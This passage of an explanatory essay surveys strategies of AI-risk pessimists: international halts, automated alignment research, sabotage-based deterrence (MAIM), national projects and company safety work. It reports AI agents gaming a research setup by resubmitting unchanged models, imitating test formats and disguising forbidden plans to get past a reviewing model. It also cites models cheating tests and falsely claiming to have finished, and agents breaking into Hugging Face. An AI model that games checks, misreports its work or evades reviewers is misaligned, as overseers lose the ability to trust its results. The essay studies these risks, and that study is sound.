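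Limited attacks have sometimes not led to wider wars. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 did not, although Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in a larger and more secret programme. No country has attacked a major nuclear power to enforce an arms agreement, so such cases are weak evidence of what would follow an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one.

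The best reply is that racing could also lead to war. A government that expected its rival to build a decisive weapon within months might attack first, and Bostrom himself lists major war among the dangers that nearly superintelligent systems could bring. Inspections let governments find out what a rival is doing before they attack, and sanctions give them an alternative to attacking. Those safeguards matter most between nuclear powers, where even a small chance of war could outweigh the benefit of stopping a project years from success.

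## The beliefs that divide pessimists from one another

People who agree that alignment is very hard still disagree about whether AI systems could do alignment research, whether slowing down helps, how much to ask of governments, and what a halt would be for. Someone who changed their mind about one of these questions could recommend a different strategy while remaining just as pessimistic.

### Whether AI systems can do the alignment research

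If AI systems could solve alignment, a halt of a few years might be enough, and nobody would need to raise a generation of more intelligent people. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have "no way of checking whether an AI-generated alignment proposal is safe or effective". Developers can train a system to play chess because the rules determine who won, but they have no set of correct answers for training a system to align superintelligence.

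The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers could get round this by handing over the work in stages. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) proposes roughly this order:

1. Developers automate empirical research, whose results they can check by experiment.
2. They use huge amounts of this automated work to improve their methods for checking everything else, such as ways of detecting AI systems that deceive their supervisors.
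3. They use the improved methods to automate conceptual research, which neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can do much to evaluate.

Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research by this definition, because other physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best humans without major advances in conceptual research.

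Plan A, which Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote, also relies on AI systems for much of the research. Supporters of this approach think each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. But small risks add up over many generations. If alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step, it would have an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and 36% of surviving fifty.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes a problem with checking even honest answers. A researcher can usually confirm an AI system's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that companies will face the same problem when they automate other sciences and will have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

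Another commenter thinks AI development may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can measure their progress by revenue and try again after a failure. Carlsmith agrees that this is very possible. He considers "capability restraint" (limiting how fast AI becomes more capable) extremely important even if automated alignment research works. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI development needs to be held back, but disagrees with them about who could do the research.

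### What the August 2026 experiment found

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the first stage of this idea. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small AI models, including deception, flattery of users, and reward hacking.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once another AI system had approved the code, they trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see each other's results, but not the test questions, and they could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

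The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new method closed. For example, raising a test result from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests and gave a method credit only if it improved the result on every test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not carry over in this way.

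Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

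A smaller experiment came closer to the staged plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

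The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing system. Chen and colleagues excluded every attempt they caught, and none of their reported methods came from those attempts. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

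### Why it doesn't settle the matter for superintelligence

The experiment shows that AI systems can fix alignment failures that people already know how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a superintelligence would do once it could overpower everyone, a failure that nobody can safely measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to improve on when a failure is too new or rare to have a test.

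In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explain how automated research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it were not trying to sabotage it. They point out that somebody must eventually combine the evidence to estimate whether the next system is safe. That requires judging how much each test reveals about real behaviour and whether several tests share the same flaw.

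Shared flaws can make a set of tests much less reliable. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from one shared blind spot, all five will miss it in at least one case in ten. Research by copies of one AI system would be especially prone to shared blind spots, because the copies have the same training.

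Training on human feedback makes the remaining errors harder to find, since it rewards work that looks right to reviewers. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

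Tests can also miss serious problems in existing systems. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but developers can make such corrections only if they survive the failure.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways automation might still work. Researchers could train AI systems on research that people can check and learn to predict how well the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgments into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready. The August experiment therefore supports the first of Carlsmith's stages but is only weak evidence for the third, the one Yudkowsky and Soares say will fail.

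### Whether slowing down helps

Miotti of ControlAI says that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide instead. In a June 2026 article for the magazine Persuasion, he gives three reasons for urgency. He sees "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Even if a scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. And within a few years, superintelligence might take so little hardware to build that nobody could monitor a ban.

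Anthropic's chief executive, who is not an alignment pessimist, believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" to study today's AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Slowing down made little sense in 2023, he writes, because studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

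How much two extra years would help depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose superintelligence is three years away. Someone who thinks alignment will take anywhere from zero to ten years, with every length equally likely, gives it a 30% chance of being solved in time. Two extra years raise that to 50%. For someone whose range is zero to 100 years, the same delay raises the chance only from 3% to 5%. Miotti's "nothing" is true only if alignment is impossible or certain to take longer than the delay allows, but by many pessimists' estimates the benefit would be small.

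In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes a position between the two. He thinks time helps, but that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

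Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that gaining an extra year or two would take much stronger measures.

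Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes developers can make it safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause they don't join. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly doubts that a pause can be enforced or would oppose one anyway.

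### Asking for a full halt or for smaller steps

MIRI wants a broad worldwide prohibition on AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that "Meta AI can't exist, OpenAI can't exist, Anthropic can't exist". ControlAI wants to prohibit only superintelligence worldwide, and its Andrea Miotti says that other AI development for defence and economic competition should continue. He would start with national bans and agreements between pairs of countries, and wants a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator.

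PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, campaigns for a treaty that would prohibit training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe and the public can control them democratically.

Others focus on rules a single country could pass. Amodei proposes an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how far AI systems can improve their successors without human involvement. Because legislation takes time, he also wants companies to agree on standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

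Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He also says outside evaluators have not received the full access companies promised. Miotti thinks export controls and pre-release testing "fall far short" of what the danger requires.

The choice between campaigns depends partly on their odds of success. Suppose a campaign for a full halt has a 2% chance of success and would reduce the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points, while a campaign for transparency rules has a 50% chance and would reduce the risk by one point. The expected reductions are nearly equal, at 0.6 and 0.5 points. Someone who gives the halt a 0.1% chance should work on transparency, while someone who thinks transparency rules barely affect the risk should work on the halt.

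The campaigns could also affect each other. Evaluators inside companies would gain experience that inspectors could use to verify a halt, and their reports might alarm legislators. But legislators who passed a transparency law might feel they had dealt with the problem. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals while arguing for a pause, so people can support both campaigns, though campaigners have limited time and money.

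### What a halt is for

Yudkowsky and Soares think human intelligence enhancement is the most promising use of a halt. They hope researchers would eventually learn to build a superintelligence whose workings they understood, instead of growing one through training.

Other supporters of a halt don't make enhancement central. Plan A would rely mainly on AI systems to do the research. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would use 20 years to build international institutions and develop the science of controlling AI. Miotti's two articles argue for prohibition without mentioning enhancement. Yampolskiy considers avoiding disaster a sufficient reason for a halt.

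A campaign has good reasons to keep enhancement in the background. Enhancement may not work, it would take decades, and some people who would support a halt find it objectionable.

The purpose of a halt affects when it should begin. If researchers need to study very capable AI systems, an early halt could deprive them of those systems, which is part of Amodei's case against stopping in 2023. Enhancement and institution-building don't need more capable AI, so people who favour them have no reason to wait. The purpose also affects when a halt should end, which could be after a scientific discovery, after a political settlement, or never.

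### What would change their recommendations

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. The other changes in the table are inferences from the reasons each person or group gives.

| Who | Current recommendation | Belief that matters most | Likely recommendation if that belief changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Shut down frontier AI development and spend decades on alignment, perhaps with enhanced researchers | Nobody can check alignment research done by AI systems | A shorter halt in which AI systems do much of the research |
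| Miotti, for ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence worldwide | No technical solution is in sight | A prohibition that ends once governments can make every developer use a proven solution |
| Lifland | Pause now and negotiate an international slowdown | Making superintelligence safe will take many years | A shorter slowdown that depends less on China |
| Amodei | Continue development at a slower pace | Developers can build AI safely | Stop Anthropic's development |

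## What pessimists propose if no international halt can be secured

By late November 2026 no government had offered to stop developing superintelligence, so pessimists also need plans for a world without a halt. Some of these plans prepare for a later halt and would eventually need rival states to cooperate, while others need only a single government, company or employee to act.

### MIRI's four scenarios

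*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Peter Barnett is a different person from Matthew Barnett, the critic of long halts.

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide.
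- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little regulation, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold one another back by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead.

They rate how much of each of four dangers every scenario involves:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
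| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and someone less worried about misalignment would fill in the first column differently. They endorse only the halt. They expect light regulation to break down because governments won't leave private companies in charge of systems that could design new weapons of mass destruction. They also doubt that investing heavily in defensive technology would make an open market safe, as some people hope, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

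Pessimists can't choose which of the four scenarios they end up in, so the agenda lists about 400 research questions spread across all of them. Some of the work is useful in several scenarios. For example, protecting AI models from theft would help a national project keep its lead and would also help enforce a halt.

### Preparing the means to halt later

The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping AI development on demand. It would have to respond quickly to an emergency such as an escaped AI system, impose a short pause, and sustain a moratorium that might last decades. The best argument for building it is that doing so commits nobody to using it. A government that thinks alignment is easy might still want to be able to shut down a terrorist group's AI project.

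Much of the work could begin in one country. A government could register large computing clusters, make developers protect their models and training methods, and pay for research on monitoring devices. Starting early matters because political will may not last. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days just to register clusters, so if a disaster made a halt popular for six months, an unprepared government could spend most of that time on registration.

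The monitoring devices could also appeal to governments that don't fear misalignment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use them to assure one another that their AI development will not upset the balance of power or undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent.

Proposals for emergency powers are less developed. Somebody has to decide in advance who can order a data centre to shut down, what evidence they need, when the order expires, and what happens to a hospital that relies on the same machines. Barnett and Scher treat the emergency plan as an open research question. MIRI's draft treaty addresses part of it by having the director's emergency changes expire unless the Council approves them.

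The main risk of this fallback is that nobody ever uses the switch. A government could also misuse it to control what its citizens do with computers, although Barnett and Scher think careful design and shared enforcement would reduce that danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of restraint that doesn't depend on trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

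1. One state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails. If it controls the system, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone may die.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it finishes.
4. Every state can foresee this, so none of them makes the attempt.

The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data to make a model perform badly. They could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

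Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Like the alignment pessimists, they consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs such a process at full speed. But they don't expect a treaty to prevent this unless it is backed by the threat of force, because armies want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid.

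MAIM is attractive mainly because it could start without a treaty. States need only recognise that their projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope MAIM would last some years and lead to inspections and enforceable agreements.

Deterring a superintelligence project is different from deterring a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

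*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

Here *I* is the loss from making the attempt, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, winning must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and more than 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Attacking first is therefore very unattractive when the enemy can reliably retaliate.

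In the same paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates everyone else and so has no retaliation to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a rival disables the project before it finishes, much as Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliating afterwards. This answers the objection, but it means the sabotage has to succeed in time.

### Whether the threats would work

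MAIM has four main premises: rivals can see a dangerous project, they know when it has gone too far, their attacks work, and the attacks don't start a wider war.

Large data centres are currently easy to spot, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software would be enough to spy on most companies. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that future projects might be underground or spread over many sites. Seeing a data centre also doesn't show how capable the model inside it is.

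Spies could also raise the alarm by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, considers missed breakthroughs and false alarms that trigger sabotage. If a government had a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival was close to superintelligence, it would have a 45% chance of making that mistake within five years. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

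In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis considers that argument circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't monitor, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat that is supposed to produce them. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail than self-defence. Barnett and Scher add that AI projects would have to keep their security within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments.

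The threshold for an attack is harder to identify than a missile launch. If AI systems do 30% of a company's research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after, a rival has no obvious day on which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

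But countries can go a long time without attacking each other's power grids, whereas AI companies are always trying to automate more of their research. Abecassis also worries that a line at full automation would come too late, because superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the gap at months to years. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or putting large numbers of them in data centres. This line would be easier to monitor, but it would prevent much of the useful AI development that MAIM is meant to allow.

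Sabotage would probably delay a project instead of ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before an attack. If attacks destroyed a month's work every four months, a two-year project would finish about eight months late. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Missiles could do more damage, but they would have to hit enough of a country's chips.

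Protecting a project would be difficult too. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the data centre during construction.

A delay might not be enough to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that stopping a project is about as bad for a state as having a rival destroy it, so the state may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that won't stop, because it forces the state to spend money on protection and pushes it toward safer methods. They also doubt that any state would continue after several rounds of escalation.

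Escalation is the most dangerous part of the plan. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the 2018 American nuclear policy, a cyberattack on an American AI project could lead to nuclear war. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The danger would grow if AI projects became hard to hack, because governments could then threaten each other only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation "dangerously unstable". Racing has risks too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

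A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Here the aims of MAIM can differ from those of alignment pessimists. Theft reduces the danger that one country will dominate the other, but it also gives a second group a system that nobody knows how to control.

Two alternatives from the research organisation RAND put more weight on stability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that rivals have less to gain from one, whereas MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable. Greater resilience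 might well prevent a war, but it would also make AI projects harder to stop, which is a drawback for pessimists.

MAIM's incentives are real but seem more likely to slow superintelligence than prevent it. The plan is most useful to someone who thinks a few extra years would be enough to negotiate inspections or make alignment work.

### A national project that uses its lead to slow down

A government that can't restrain its rivals might try to stay ahead of them and use its lead to work on safety. It could merge its leading AI companies, or supervise them closely, so that they no longer had to race one another. When its systems became dangerous, it would pause to study them while its rivals were still catching up. The best argument for this plan is that one government could carry it out alone.

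The lead would have to be long enough to matter, and in Gan's model the follower catches up only about 12 months after the leader stops completely. A small coalition could gain more time if the Netherlands and Taiwan stopped selling chip-making machines and advanced chips to everyone outside the group, because outsiders would have to build their own supply chains. But outsiders would probably see the cutoff as an attempt to dominate them.

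Barnett and Scher list seven things that a more ambitious American project, aimed at controlling AI worldwide, would have to do: keep its lead, keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using that advantage to seize power. If each had an 80% chance given the others, the project would have a 21% chance of achieving all seven. A project meant only to gain time for safety research could skip the decisive advantage, but it would then need another way to stop its rivals when they caught up.

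Rivals might not wait to see which kind of project it was. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a secret compound in an American desert. China could see the compound by satellite, and many of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating, in a paper described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They expect such a race to increase the risks of war and loss of control, and to weaken liberal democracy.

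A government might also refuse to slow down when the time came. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10% if the alternative was losing to a rival. Officials could reduce this problem by writing down which test results would make them stop before the AI project began, and by giving someone outside the project the power to enforce that commitment.

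*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* includes successful but careful AI projects among its four main kinds of intervention, but acknowledges that many people worried about extinction assume such projects do more harm than good. Wei Dai complained that MIRI's plan from around 2013 encouraged others to race, and this complaint would apply even more to a government project.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

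Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans by how much political will they need. His Plan A is a general category, not the AI Futures Project's specific scenario of the same name, which he co-wrote.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Rough time for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top security priority | One to three years |
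| C | The leading company, with little government help | Two to nine months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside a company that won't slow down much | Almost none |

The plans discourage people from preparing for cooperation that nobody has offered. A two-year programme to develop a new training method might be the best choice under Plan B but would be useless under Plan D, where employees need something they can finish before the next model comes out.

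How much the differences between these plans matter depends on why alignment is hard. If safety research is just running late, moving from Plan D to Plan C could save many lives. If the problem needs decades of work or more intelligent researchers, even Plan A may not provide enough time, and a few extra months would hardly change anything.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice by "Ryan and Thomas" for a responsible company under Plan C, including how it should change its decisions if events don't go as expected. They call their document "a very rough draft", and a company in this position has no reliable method to follow.

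### Safety work inside companies

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes what a company acting alone might do. Its researchers would audit a model repeatedly during training, using several methods. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier version and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable. That explanation could be valuable evidence for governments, because it would come from a company with strong commercial reasons to claim success.

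Whether to trust a model that passes an audit depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose audits pass every aligned model and one in ten misaligned models. If one training attempt in five produces an aligned model, about 29% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, about 91% will be. Alignment pessimists and Anthropic could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same successful audit.

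Under Plan D, a small group might only be able to take measures that need few resources, such as monitoring what AI agents write or checking that a test environment is isolated. These measures can still matter, as OpenAI's failure to monitor the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. But fixing small problems may make AI products more reliable, and therefore more profitable, without making superintelligence any safer.

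### Whistleblowing and refusing to take part

Employees can also tell outsiders what their company is doing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff report dangers anonymously and without punishment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him a fortune in shares. OpenAI later released former employees from such agreements. A California law signed in 2025 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

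Whistleblowing could help in cases like the Hugging Face incident. A regulator who had heard in May about the warning signs inside OpenAI could have demanded changes before the July attack. But a whistleblower is much less useful if nobody has the power or will to act on the warning.

A person can refuse to work on advanced AI without anyone else's cooperation. The direct effect is usually small because the company can hire someone else, but it is larger when the person is hard to replace or when many people refuse together and say why. Refusing also conflicts with Plan D, which needs worried people inside the companies. An engineer has a good reason to leave if she thinks her work mainly brings superintelligence closer, but a better case for staying if she runs monitoring that nobody else would bother with.

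### Improving small odds

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity would very probably not survive, but that people should still try to improve its chances. He later endorsed a comment explaining that only the title and the final answer were jokes.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the proposed goal as maximising the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and doubling them adds one bit to the log odds. Raising a 1% chance of survival to 2% counts about as much as raising a 50% chance to 67%. On this scale, someone who achieves only a tiny improvement can still feel it was worthwhile.

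*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why aiming to raise the log odds of survival might help. People who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, even when some actions would be better than others. They may stay in bed in despair, or spend a high salary on short-term pleasures. A goal they can make progress on may keep them working. But the log odds scale is only a psychological aid, because when two actions have certain effects, the one that gives the higher chance of survival also gives the higher log odds.

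Yudkowsky also warned against treating an unlikely assumption as true just because a plan would look hopeless without it. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being right, is preparing for a situation that has a one in a thousand chance of being real.

He insisted that desperation does not excuse people from ordinary ethics. Schemes that involve violence or fraud usually fail, and they destroy the trust that any later cooperation would need. This is compatible with his 2023 proposal in TIME that countries in a treaty should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, because he wanted governments to announce and openly enforce this policy and was not encouraging individuals to attack anyone.

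*Don't die with dignity* replies that the phrase is depressing and prefers an expression from card games, "play to your outs." A losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and the player should assume that one will come and prepare to use it. For AI, a sudden surge of political will might be an out, which is another reason to have plans for a halt ready.

### Whether fallbacks weaken the demand for a halt

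A government that hears about a fallback may conclude that it doesn't need a halt. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that good alignment plans have this problem, since they could give people an excuse to go "full speed ahead". The author publishes such plans anyway, for the sake of honesty and because they might work.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update also described candid communication as a way to make its ideas about AI politically acceptable to discuss. An organisation that believes only a halt is likely to work would mislead people if it asked for something milder because that sounded more reasonable, but it can still honestly describe a fallback as a worse option.

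*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for planning across many scenarios. Comparing several routes can show which depend on the fewest conditions, and the essay interprets Barnett and Scher's report as showing that the Off Switch depends on the fewest. Thinking about fallbacks can therefore strengthen the argument for a halt.

How serious this worry is depends partly on how likely a halt is. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% with a halt and 80% without one, and a fallback would lower the 80% to 75%. If a halt has a 30% chance of happening, the fallback does more harm than good only if it cuts that chance by more than about six points. If a halt has a 5% chance, the fallback is worth having even if it rules out a halt.

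The fallbacks also differ in whether they would help or hinder a halt. Registering chips and planning for emergencies would make one easier. Safety work inside companies probably has little effect, unless the companies use it to argue against regulation. A national project is the most likely to hinder a halt, because it would give a government a large investment to protect and convince rivals that the government wanted to win. The threat of sabotage under MAIM might push states toward inspections, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but a real attack could make them unwilling to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.
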